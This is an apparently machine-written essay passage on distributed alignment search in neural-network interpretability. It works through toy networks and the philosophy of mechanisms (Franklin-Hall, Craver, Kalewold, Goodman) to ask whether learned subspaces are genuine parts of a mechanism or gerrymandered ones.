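# Real and gerrymandered parts when the parts of a neural network mechanism are learned subspaces

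## Subspaces, causal variables and the search that matches them

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing whether a trained neural network carries out a given algorithm, and for finding where the algorithm's quantities lie in the network's internal activity. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computation inside it. The search returns a subspace, a set of directions in the network's activity that an experimenter can copy from one run into another as if it held a single variable of the algorithm. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which applies DAS to language models, describes such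 a subspace as one in which a variable "can be localized and manipulated". An experimenter can observe manipulation directly, but localisation is a claim about how the network is put together and is much harder to establish. The dispute over learned subspaces is about inferring localisation from manipulation.

### Hidden states and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes another list from it. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). *ReFT* (2024) describes how each token has its own list at every layer, computed from the lists of the layer before. The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. A hidden state of n numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with n axes, one for each neuron. Hidden states have 768 numbers in the base version of the language model BERT and several thousand in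 larger models.

Geiger and colleagues see no reason to assume in advance that a variable sits in a single neuron, or in a group of neurons set aside for it. They call this assumption localist. Paul Smolensky pointed out in 1986 that a concept may be a pattern across many neurons, and that one neuron may take part in many such patterns. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives the same reason for looking beyond neurons, namely that networks often spread what they represent over overlapping directions.

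A network small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen. Geiger and colleagues built it to compute conjunction: it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. It has two hidden neurons, with values

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2.

(The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20°.) The network adds the two values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero.

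| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network is right on all four inputs, but each of its two hidden neurons mixes x1 and x2. The mixing disappears if we describe the same hidden states in different coordinates. Every hidden state is x1 times the arrow (0.94, 0.34) plus x2 times the arrow (−0.34, 0.94). The arrows are perpendicular, and the one for x1 points 20° above the horizontal axis. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 moves the hidden state one unit along the x1 arrow without changing its position along the other, so x1 has its own direction even though it has no neuron of its own.

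A subspace is the set of all combinations of one or more chosen directions. In the plane of the example, the line through the origin at 20° is a one-dimensional subspace. In a 768-dimensional space, two independent directions span a plane and sixteen span a sixteen-dimensional subspace, where the same arithmetic applies. Projecting a hidden state onto a subspace keeps only the component that lies within it. For the line at 20°, that component is 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2, which gives x1 for every input in the table.

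### An algorithm to compare with

DAS needs a hypothesis about what the network computes. The hypothesis is a high-level algorithm, a small causal model with named variables and a rule for computing each one from others. Because the model is causal, one can intervene on it by setting a variable to some value, ignoring its rule, and computing everything downstream as usual. Below, a causal variable is an intermediate quantity in such an algorithm.

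The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the correct output is

y = (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4).

The output is true when both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) give true, and (A, B, C, C) gives false. The natural algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Its intermediate variables are "x1 = x2" and "x3 = x4".

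Geiger and colleagues considered two other algorithms that solve the task. One computes "x1 = x2" as its only intermediate variable and leaves the rest to the final step. The other stores only the identity of x1 and does all the comparing at the end. All three algorithms give the right answer on every input, so testing the network's answers cannot show which of them, if any, the network uses.

Interventions can tell them apart. In the input (A, A, B, C), only the first pair matches, so the answer is false. In (B, D, C, C), only the second pair matches, so the answer is also false. If we run the natural algorithm on (A, A, B, C) but give "x1 = x2" the value it has for (B, D, C, C), both intermediate variables are false. They agree, so the output is true, which neither input produces on its own. If a network stores "x1 = x2" somewhere, replacing the stored value in the same way should make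 the network output "true" as well.

This transplant is an interchange intervention. The base is the input being processed, here (A, A, B, C), and the source is the input that supplies the copied value.

### How the search works

For a network trained on hierarchical equality, with "x1 = x2" as the variable of interest, DAS goes as follows.

1. The experimenter chooses a layer, and a number of dimensions k for the variable to occupy.
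2. The network processes the base and the source up to that layer, which gives two hidden states, h_base and h_source.
3. An orthogonal matrix Q multiplies both. Such a matrix turns the axes and leaves all lengths and angles alone. The first k coordinates along the turned axes belong to "x1 = x2".
4. Those k coordinates of the source replace the same k coordinates of the base. The base keeps its others.
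5. The inverse of Q turns the result back to the neuron axes, and the remaining layers run on it.
6. The experimenter compares the network's output with the output of the algorithm under the matching intervention. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains networks, adjusts Q to shrink the difference, and the procedure starts again with other pairs.

Training changes only Q, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 examples of this kind to train Q for the hierarchical equality network, ran the training from three random starting points, and reported the best result.

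Steps 3 to 5 collapse into one formula. Let S be the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. After the swap, the turned hidden state is Q·h_base + S(Q·h_source − Q·h_base). Turning it back means multiplying by the inverse of Q, which for an orthogonal matrix is just its transpose Qᵀ, and the result is

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base), where P = QᵀSQ.

P is the projection onto the subspace. The operation takes the difference between the two hidden states, keeps the component that lies in the subspace, and adds it to the base. *ReFT* writes the same operation with a matrix R that holds only the k relevant rows of Q, so that P = RᵀR. A two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional hidden state then needs about a thousand learned numbers instead of a quarter of a million. Rotating the k rows among themselves leaves P unchanged, so the search determines a subspace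 but not the axes inside it.

The conjunction network supplies the numbers. Let the variable be the first input, let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), and let the subspace be the line at 20°. From the table, h_base = (−0.34, 0.94) and h_source = (0.94, 0.34), so the difference is (1.28, −0.60). Its component along (0.94, 0.34) is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60, which is 1 up to rounding. The projected difference is therefore (0.94, 0.34), and

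h′ = (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28).

That is the hidden state for the input (1, 1). The network outputs "true", as the conjunction algorithm does when its first variable comes from (1, 0) and its second from (0, 1).

The correct angle was known in advance here, but in a trained network it has to be found. Testing groups of neurons one by one would take too long, and it also assumes that each variable is stored in its own group of neurons. A layer of 32 neurons contains about 600 million groups of sixteen. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or nineteen years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds.

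Gradient descent does not make two of the choices in the procedure. The first is the number of dimensions k, which the experimenter sets. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over k, and uses a variant that learns the size of the subspace together with the matrix. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms* fixes k at 1 and repeats the search at every layer and position. The second is the type of alignment map. An alignment map is any invertible function that re-describes hidden states in new coordinates and assigns some of these coordinates to a causal variable. Standard DAS allows only rotation maps, which are given by an orthogonal matrix. This restriction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode the variables they use in linear subspaces.

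The search can fail even when it is free to choose any rotation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a language model for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic problems, using a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. The learned subspaces took up about half of a 4,096-dimensional hidden state. On 64 new pairs of problems, swapping them produced the exact answer that a changed carry would give once for one version (1.6%) and eight times for the other (12.5%). These models may still have a carry variable, because the search had 1,024 training pairs to fit a matrix of nearly seventeen million entries and may have missed it. But the result shows that the search does not find a working rotation for every variable, so a success provides some information.

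### Interchange intervention accuracy and causal abstraction

The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level algorithm predicts. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals accuracy on the task.

The conjunction network has four possible bases and four possible sources, which make sixteen pairs. If the first input is aligned with the line at 20°, all sixteen swaps match the algorithm's output, so IIA is 100%. If it is aligned with the neuron h1 instead, fifteen match. The exception is the base (0, 1) with the source (1, 1). The algorithm gives "true", but the network has h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 0.94 after the swap and falls short of its threshold by 0.26. Geiger and colleagues use this kind of mismatch to show that the alignment with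 neurons fails.

But even the failed alignment scores 94%. Swapping nothing at all would score 75%, because in twelve of the sixteen pairs the algorithm's answer is the same with or without the intervention. An IIA figure means little unless we know what an irrelevant swap would score on the same pairs. For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues balanced the two labels, so guessing scores 50%. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses a stricter control, which swaps a random subspace, and credits the learned subspace only with its margin above that control's score.

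IIA is a practical stand-in for a relation called causal abstraction, which is defined relative to a map that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map if two procedures give the same values for every input and every intervention that has a translation. The first procedure is to intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state. The second is to translate the input and the intervention, then run the algorithm under the translated intervention. DAS relies on this version of causal abstraction. Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that several closely related versions are in use and that researchers have not agreed on which suits which purpose.

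In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the relation on a network whose weights they set by hand to compute hierarchical equality. Each of the four objects in an input has one of three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. Of the eight neurons in the first hidden layer, four belong to "x1 = x2" and four to "x3 = x4". The network and the algorithm agree on all 6,561 pairs of a base and a source for swapping either variable, and on all 531,441 triples for swapping both from separate sources. The paper also divides the passage from network to algorithm into three successive operations: ignoring the neurons that belong to no variable, treating each remaining group as a single unit, and merging the numerical states of a unit that count as the same value, so that a list of real numbers becomes "true" or "false". With a trained network, the rotation comes before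 these operations, because the groups one needs are seldom groups of neurons.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that at 100% IIA the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and below that it does so approximately, to the degree that IIA indicates. This is right, but even a score of 100% is limited in what it shows. The score compares only outputs. It covers only hidden states that can be assembled from states the network reaches on real inputs, and in anything larger than a toy network it comes from a sample of input pairs. It is also always relative to a map between the algorithm and the network, and in DAS that map is the one that scored highest.

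### From a usable variable to a part

Because the field is called "mechanistic", the definition of a mechanism may help show what would make a subspace more than usable. Philosophers of science have worked for decades on what a mechanism is, mostly with biology in mind, and most now accept a deliberately thin definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities, or parts, whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for that phenomenon. In the trained network, the phenomenon is its correct verdicts on pairs of pairs. The activities are the computations each layer performs on the hidden state it receives, and the order of the layers supplies at least some of the organisation.

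The minimal definition is hard to apply here because it does not settle what counts as an entity. Its defenders leave the term open on purpose, so that each science can make it as strict as it needs. An investigator studying the heart or the cell usually has candidates, such as a valve or a membrane, before theorising starts. In a hidden state, the only such candidates are the neurons, and they are often the wrong units. *Causal Abstraction* calls it a "vexed question" whether to divide a network into single activations, directions or whole components, and proposes treating any particular division as an empirical hypothesis.

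How strongly a high IIA from DAS supports such a hypothesis depends on which maps between network and algorithm are allowed, though many would say it settles the matter. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that a system implements a computation when the two are related by causal abstraction. On that account, a subspace that stands in this relation to "x1 = x2" might seem to qualify as a part, but the paper acknowledges this dependence on the choice of maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with flexible enough maps, practically any network aligns with any algorithm.

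The same worry arises without flexible maps. In the conjunction network, the first input lies along the line at 20° by construction. An experimenter who did not know this and tried other angles would find, by checking the sixteen pairs, that every line from 14° to 23° scores 100%. The coordinate along the line at 14° is the first input minus about a tenth of the second. Swapping it also carries over that small contribution from the second input, but never puts the sum on the wrong side of the threshold. The score therefore gives a search that stops at 100% no basis for choosing 20° over 14°.

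In this network, an investigator could soon correct the mistake by reading the weights, and a finer measure than true or false would pick out the right angle. In a network with thousands of dimensions, the score is often most of the evidence an investigator has. A high IIA shows that a subspace can be used as a variable, because copying its value from one run to another changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Does it also show that the subspace is a part of the mechanism, with a boundary that was already in the network before the search found it?

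## What makes a part gerrymandered

Philosophers of science call a part gerrymandered when its boundary reflects the investigator's choice of definition and not the causal organisation of the system. The term comes from electoral districts whose outlines a party has drawn to suit itself. The streets and voters in such a district are real, and officials may count its votes correctly, but its outline depends more on the party's interests than on the town.

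Whether a subspace of a hidden state is gerrymandered depends on how earlier layers write to the hidden state and how later layers read from it. Earlier layers write along a direction if changes in the input move the hidden state along it. Later layers read a direction if moving the hidden state along it changes what they compute. A subspace can fail to match this writing and reading in three ways, and interchange interventions can succeed in all three.

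### Joined directions, slices and map-made variables

A joined direction combines directions that the network keeps separate. Suppose hidden states separate along one direction according to whether x1 = x2, but later layers do not read that direction. Later layers do read a second direction, but x1 and x2 never move the hidden state along it. The diagonal between the two has a component along each, so a swap along the diagonal adds part of the difference between base and source in the first direction to the second, and the output changes. The diagonal then behaves as if it stored whether x1 = x2, although the network never passes anything from one direction to the other.

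A part can be gerrymandered because it is an arbitrary slice of a unit that the network uses as a whole. Suppose a network stores the hour as a point on a clock face, in a plane with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, and later layers read both. One o'clock is (0.50, 0.87) and seven o'clock is (−0.50, −0.87). If an experimenter copies only the horizontal coordinate from one o'clock into seven o'clock, the result is (0.50, −0.87), which is five o'clock. An algorithm whose variables are horizontal and vertical position predicts this result, so the swap counts as a success. But an algorithm based on any other pair of perpendicular lines in the plane would be equally successful, and nothing in the network favours the horizontal direction.

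A map-made variable exists only through the alignment map. Suppose a layer copies two inputs, each 0 or 1, and later layers compute whether they differ. The hidden state is (x1, x2). An experimenter can re-describe it using x1 and a second coordinate that is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. Together these determine x2, so the re-description is invertible and counts as an alignment map. If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1), their new coordinates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the source's second coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), which translates back to the hidden state (1, 0), and the later layers correctly output that the inputs differ. The intervention succeeds for all sixteen pairs of base and source, even though the comparison is computed by the map and not by the layer. A rotation could not have produced this coordinate. Rotated coordinates are weighted sums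 of the old ones, and a weighted sum that is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 2 for (1, 1), where the new coordinate is 0.

### Why geometry does not pick out a direction

A search restricted to rotations avoids that last example but still has too many candidates. Even a plane has infinitely many lines through the origin, one for each angle from 0° up to 180°, and spaces with more dimensions leave more freedom in choosing a line. A rotation can turn any of these lines onto any other without changing any lengths or angles. So if we know only that a hidden state is a point in a space with lengths and angles, we have no grounds for preferring one line to another.

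The network that computes conjunction can be described in different coordinates, and no description is more correct than the others. In neuron coordinates, it adds h1 and h2 and subtracts 1.8. If the axes are rotated by 20° so that they carry the two inputs, the same network computes 1.28·x1 + 0.60·x2 − 1.8. If they are instead rotated by 45° from the neuron axes, it multiplies one coordinate by 1.41, does not use the other, and subtracts 1.8. All three descriptions give the same outputs for every hidden state.

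The weights distinguish some lines from the rest. The network writes its first input along the line at 20° and its second along the line at 110°, and its final step reads only the component at 45°. The line at 20° is therefore the right answer to where the network holds its first input, and the line at 45° is the right answer to which feature of the hidden state fixes the verdict. Swapping along the 45° line carries over the source's verdict completely. Both answers rest on causal facts about the network. The line at 14° also scored 100% for the first input, but it is not the right answer to either question.

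### Franklin-Hall's objection

The problem of telling good parts from gerrymandered ones is older than interpretability. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) raises it as an objection to the "new mechanists", a group of philosophers that includes William Bechtel, Carl Craver, Lindley Darden and Stuart Glennan. They hold that scientists, especially biologists, explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it.

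Her example is a neuron, which releases neurotransmitters (signalling chemicals) at one end when it receives them at the other. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitters bind to channels in the cell's membrane, and the channels open and let sodium ions rush in. This changes the voltage across the membrane, which opens further channels, and the change travels along the cell. At the far end, calcium enters, and small packets of neurotransmitter empty into the space outside the cell.

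The same cell can also be divided into four chunks, each about a quarter of its length. Neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on to the fourth, which releases neurotransmitters. This account is true, mentions several organised parts and puts causes before effects, but no physiologist would offer it as an explanation. Franklin-Hall calls its fault a carving error.

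She separates this fault from two others. The first is describing the cell atom by atom, which is the wrong level of detail. The second is citing a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies binding but doesn't affect what follows, which mistakes a correlation for a cause. A direction that varies with "x1 = x2" but is never read by later layers is like the vibration. Interchange interventions were designed to catch this second mistake, since swapping an unread direction has no effect. They offer no comparable protection against quarter-neurons, because quarter-neurons are real causes of the release.

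The objection can be set out as an argument with two premises.

1. A mechanistic description explains a phenomenon only if it cites the mechanism's proper parts.
2. The criteria that mechanists have published for proper parts also admit badly carved ones.
3. Therefore the mechanists' account does not tell good explanations from bad ones.

Mechanists themselves accept the first premise. Craver writes of cutting mechanisms at their joints, and Bechtel rejects arbitrary divisions of a whole. One could object that the quarter-neuron story does explain the release, though incompletely, because it leaves out how one quarter affects the next. But missing detail is only part of the problem, because the cuts between the quarters would still be arbitrary however fully each quarter was described.

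To support the second premise, Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons meet each of the criteria. Physiologists can measure a quarter-neuron's properties with ordinary instruments, and they can interfere with it to stop the release. It exists in healthy animals, and whatever it contributes to the release persists under all conditions in which the neuron works. We would need evidence from networks to tell whether subspaces meet the criteria as easily.

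Mechanists have sometimes deferred to scientific practice, counting as the proper parts of a mechanism those that the relevant field already accepts. Franklin-Hall compares this to a cynic's definition of species as whatever taxonomists recognise as species. Such a definition may pick out the right things, but it doesn't explain why they are right. This approach is even weaker for neural networks, because interpretability researchers haven't yet agreed on what the parts are.

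She concludes that mechanists have named the distinction between components and mere pieces without giving a criterion for drawing it. She does not argue that mechanisms lack proper parts or that mechanists have said anything false.

### Parts that recur across explanations

In *On the Activities and Parts of the Mechanisms of Life*, Kalewold (2021) tries to justify the practice that the fallback only describes. He first rejects some simpler standards. Preferring the account with the fewest parts would exclude quarter-neurons, but it would favour a "neuron+" that includes the gap between one neuron and the next. Natural boundaries work for the liver, which anatomists identified correctly while still wrong about what it does. They work less well for a nerve fibre, whose insulating sheath is interrupted at intervals, so either the sheath or the cell membrane might count as its edge. Instruments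 do not settle the matter either, because scientists need theory to interpret the results.

The choice of k, the number of dimensions in the subspace DAS learns, has the same weakness as the preference for few parts. An experimenter who always picks the smallest subspace that works may capture only part of a larger unit, and one who allows many dimensions may combine several variables.

On Kalewold's own account, a good part has properties that enable it to do something, does something in the mechanism at hand, and belongs to an "explanatory mosaic". The mosaic is a web of explanatory relations between parts and properties. One thing stands in such a relation to another if intervening on the first changes the second, and only relations that hold over a wide range of interventions count. Good parts stand in many such relations. Neurons, for example, appear in explanations of how nervous systems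 evolved, how embryos develop and how signals travel, whereas a quarter-neuron appears only in an account of neurotransmitter release contrived to include it. The standard avoids defining good parts by mechanisms and mechanisms by good parts, because the mosaic includes explanations by descent, which do not describe mechanisms.

This is the most useful reply for subspaces because it suggests evidence to look for. A subspace that DAS finds for "x1 = x2" on one task has a stronger claim to being a real part if it also explains the network's errors, if the network uses it in another task, or if researchers can trace how it formed during training, which is the closest thing a network has to a line of descent. A subspace that does nothing outside the experiment that produced it resembles a gerrymandered part such as a quarter-neuron.

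But the standard is hard to apply strictly. A network trained only on hierarchical equality offers few other explanations in which a part could recur, yet it may still have proper parts. Whether a part belongs to the mosaic also depends on what researchers have investigated so far, so a part that nobody has studied would look the same as one that explains nothing else. Kalewold does not claim that his conditions are necessary and sufficient. We can take recurrence as evidence that a boundary is real without claiming that recurrence makes it real.

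### How far boundaries depend on interests

Some philosophers would reject the demand for a boundary that is independent of the investigator. According to Winning's *Mechanistic Causation and Constraints*, a recurring theme in the mechanist literature is that scientists' interests partly determine where a mechanism begins and ends. A mechanism is always the mechanism for some phenomenon, and scientists choose which phenomenon to explain. Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into deciding where one mechanism stops and another starts. Kaiser reports in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that Bechtel (2015) goes further and argues that mechanisms with definite boundaries do not exist. On his view, scientists impose the boundaries as an idealisation that helps them build explanations.

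Kaiser answers that realists can agree that scientists choose the phenomenon and that the choice may reflect passing interests. Realists can still hold that once scientists have specified the phenomenon closely enough, what belongs to its mechanism is a fact about the world. She adds that Bechtel's position, taken literally, implies that the world contains loose entities and activities but no mechanisms.

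The realist answer works for a mechanism's outer boundary but helps much less with the boundaries between its parts. The textbook account and the quarter-neuron account explain the same phenomenon, specified in the same words, and cover the same cell. Fixing the phenomenon therefore determines which material is relevant but not how to divide it. The same is true of subspaces. In the clock example, the output to be explained may establish that the whole plane matters, but not whether to cut it along the horizontal, along some other line, or not at all.

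Winning offers a way to be a realist about the patterns of what would happen under which conditions, rather than about how a system is divided into parts. Causal powers belong to individual things, so if perspective affects what we count as one thing, it also affects which powers we attribute to it. The patterns do not vary with perspective. He builds on Sandra Mitchell's view that there are several correct ways to divide the world, which reflect both its causal structure and our interests. In the conjunction network, the lines at 20° and 45° are correct answers to different questions. The effect on the output of a swap along either line does not depend on which line an investigator calls a part.

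Several divisions can be correct without all of them being correct. The definition of a gerrymandered part still works if we first settle on the investigator's question, then ask whether anything in the network favours this boundary over its rivals for that question. For the first input, the weights favour 20° over 14° even though the scores are equal. For the hour, nothing favours the horizontal line over any other, so the slice is gerrymandered.

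With DAS, the investigator also has to choose more than the phenomenon. The most important of these other choices is the high-level algorithm, because it specifies in advance the only variables the search can look for.

### Grue and the choice of variables

Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how much can depend on such a list. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* he invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

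The form of a definition does not show whether "green" or "grue" is the artificial term, because each vocabulary can define the other. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but "green" can be defined that way too. To show this, Goodman added "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it.

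Hierarchical equality contains an example of the same kind. Let P be "x1 = x2" and Q be "x3 = x4". Let R be true when P and Q have the same value. Then Q is true exactly when P and R have the same value, so we can define Q from P and R just as we defined R from P and Q. The natural algorithm computes P and Q from their own pairs of inputs, then compares them. Another algorithm also gives the right output on every input, but it computes P from the first pair and R directly from all four inputs, then outputs R.

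The two algorithms differ in what counts as changing only P. Suppose P is true and Q is false for some input, so that R is false, and we then set P to false. In the natural algorithm, Q stays false, so P and Q now match and the output becomes true. In the rival algorithm, R stays false, and so does the output. Described in terms of P and Q, the intervention on the rival algorithm changes both, because Q must be true when P and R are both false.

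The rival also shows how a search for P can go wrong. Its P has no influence on the output, so it predicts that swapping P never changes the network's answer. In any network that solves the task, every direction that later layers ignore would therefore score 100% as the place where P is stored.

Philosophers of causation have studied this problem. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables, each a translation of the other, can describe one causal system equally well. Frederick Eberhardt's *Green and Grue Causal Variables* (2016) extends this result to systems of linear equations and examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, helps to choose between the sets. James Woodward's *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016) assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and proposes criteria for choosing them.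 One criterion is that it should be possible to set each variable while holding the others fixed.

In this example, neither simplicity nor the ability to set variables independently distinguishes the natural algorithm from its rival. All four combinations of P and R are possible, just as all four combinations of P and Q are. The natural algorithm has six dependencies, because two inputs feed each variable and two variables feed the output. The rival has seven. But if R takes P and the last two inputs instead of all four inputs, the rival also has six, and simplicity no longer favors the natural algorithm.

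Whether a part is gerrymandered depends on the network, and the same definition can pick out a real quantity at one layer and an artefact at another. R is a natural enough quantity, since it is the correct answer and some late layer has to hold it. But at an earlier layer that holds only P and Q, each along its own direction, R would be a map-made variable. If the search is restricted to rotations, no coordinate at that earlier layer can equal R, because R is not a weighted sum of P and Q. The restriction still allows weighted sums that the network never uses. One example is the coordinate at 14° in the conjunction network, a small grue-like variable equal to the first input minus a tenth of the second.

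### Whether a subspace can be a part at all

A more basic objection is that a subspace is not a part at all, so the question of where its boundaries lie does not arise. On Kaiser's account, the parts of a mechanism are material objects that have positions in space, typically have sizes and shapes, and bear properties that enable them to act. Glennan also includes location in space among the necessary conditions for being an entity. A subspace has no size or shape of its own. The lines at 20° and 110° in the conjunction network involve the same two neurons, so no physical cut could separate them. On this view, the part is the layer, and the layer's position along a line is one of its properties, much as temperature is a property of a gas.

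Some accounts have weaker requirements for parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a mechanism is depicted as a process from inputs to outputs, its entities need not be clearly localised or spatially separate. It also reports a view on which one first identifies the activities, then counts whatever contributes to them as parts. On another view, which goes back to Herbert Simon, parts are clusters whose members interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside. Kaiser herself denies that natural boundaries mark out the components of mechanisms, since the mechanism of muscle contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre.

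These concessions do not go quite far enough to cover subspaces. Most of the accounts relax the requirement that parts have clear boundaries more than the requirement that they be material. A neurotransmitter outside the fibre is still a material object, and a thing with a vague location still has a location.

A better reply to the objection is that if parts must be material objects with positions, the neurons and layers of an artificial network are not parts either. An artificial neuron is a number that a program computes. The computer may store it in different places in memory on different runs, and may overwrite it a moment later. Anyone who accepts neurons as parts of such a network already identifies parts by their place in the computation, and a subspace can have a place in the computation too.

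The question about boundaries remains if one calls a subspace a property of the layer instead of a part, because a layer has as many properties of this kind as there are lines, and some of them will be gerrymandered. Franklin-Hall argues similarly that one cannot dismiss the relevant properties of quarter-neurons as peculiar without an account of good properties, which mechanists have not given. One therefore needs much the same evidence whether one calls a subspace a part or a property.

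### Craver's criteria

The most systematic list of criteria for good parts comes from Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007), a book about explanation in neuroscience. Franklin-Hall quotes four conditions from it. The last column of the table restates each as a question about a subspace.

| Condition | What it requires of a component | Question for a learned subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Devices that work on independent principles can detect it | Do methods other than DAS find the same subspace? |
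| Manipulability | Manipulating it can change other entities | Does swapping it change what later layers compute? |
| Plausibility | It exists in the system under normal conditions, not only in contrived or pathological ones | Does the network use it on ordinary inputs? |
| Stability | It has a stable cluster of properties, about which stable generalisations hold | Does it keep its role when the inputs or the task change? |

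Craver also states a separate test, mutual manipulability, under which changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole should change the part.

Franklin-Hall notes that Craver offered the four conditions partly to separate real parts from fictional ones, which appear in a model but not in the system. Quarter-neurons are real, so it makes sense that they meet the conditions. The conditions have a better chance with subspaces, because two of the three kinds of gerrymandering are close to fictions. A joined direction suggests a connection that the network does not have, and a map-made variable suggests a computation that the layer has not performed. The conditions might exclude both even if they never exclude a slice.

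Plausibility needs some adjustment before it can help distinguish real parts from gerrymandered ones, because a line at any angle exists in the space of hidden states whatever the network does. Under normal conditions, however, the hidden state may not move along that line. If ordinary inputs never shift the hidden state along a direction that affects later layers, but a swap does, then the change in output shows how the network responds in a state that it does not enter by itself.

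## Stable properties and detection by independent methods

Craver's stability condition requires a part to stay the same when its surroundings change, and his robustness condition requires it to stay the same when the method of detection changes. Philosophers have stated this idea of staying the same under change in at least three versions, which require different experiments on a subspace.

### Three versions of the criterion

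Stuart Glennan's 1996 version is the strictest. It requires parts to have "a kind of robustness and reality apart from their place within that mechanism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added that it should in principle be possible to take a part out and consider its properties in another context. Kaiser gives the example of ATPases, proteins that transport ions across a membrane. They occur in many mechanisms in many organisms, and they keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation.

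Craver's stability condition is less demanding. It requires roughly that a part's properties occur together reliably enough for what we learn about the part on one occasion to hold on the next, and it can be met without removing anything. For a subspace, the relevant properties are which inputs move the hidden state along it and how that movement affects later layers.

The third version is about evidence. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, held that what is real is what we can detect in several independent ways. Methods are independent in this sense if they would fail for different reasons, which makes them unlikely to share an error. Craver's robustness condition also requires detection by several independent methods.

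The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Glennan's version is perhaps too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. An intermediate compound that exists only briefly between two reactions may fall apart when a chemist tries to isolate it, yet the second reaction depends on it. Hidden states are short-lived too, since a network computes new ones on every run. If a subspace is stable, it is because its role persists from run to run.

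Kaiser allows that many components are stable and robust, but she suspects, more generally, that these features cannot identify components. She does not argue for this, but the cases above support it. Short-lived compounds suggest that stability is not necessary, and quarter-neurons show that it is not sufficient, since they are as stable as whole neurons. The horizontal coordinate of the clock face is also stable, because it keeps its role at every hour, but it is an arbitrary slice. Stability tests are therefore better at detecting subspaces that work by accident than badly placed cuts.

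### Four tests for a subspace

Nobody can take a subspace out of its network. It is a set of directions relative to the axes of one layer, and without the layers that write to it and read from it, a position along those directions is only a number. The nearest substitute is to keep the directions and change the network around them. This makes sense when the new network is produced by training the original further, because training starts from the original's weights and the axes may keep roughly the same meaning.

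| Test | Version it matches | How an artefact could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The same subspace works on new inputs, wordings and tasks | Craver's | The new cases share whatever made it work on the old ones |
| It still works after further training | Glennan's, with a changed network in place of removal | Training hardly changed the relevant weights |
| A repeated search finds it again | Wimsatt's, weakly, because the method is the same | The search has the same bias every time |
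| Methods with different assumptions find it | Wimsatt's, in full | The methods share an assumption after all |

The conjunction network shows how the second test can break a tie. With a threshold of 1.8, every line from 14° to 23° scores 100% for the first input. Suppose further training raises the threshold to 1.85. The network still answers all four inputs correctly, because (1, 1) gives a sum of 1.88 and no other input gives more than 1.28. But among whole-degree lines, only those from 18° to 21° still score 100%. Along the line at 14°, the swap from source (1, 1) into base (0, 1) gives a sum of just over 1.80, which is above the old threshold but below the new one. As the threshold approaches 1.88, the range narrows toward 20°.

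Failing the test is harder to interpret. If training instead turned the first input's direction from 20° to 40°, the line at 20° would be right for the network before training but not after.

### New prompts for the same comparison

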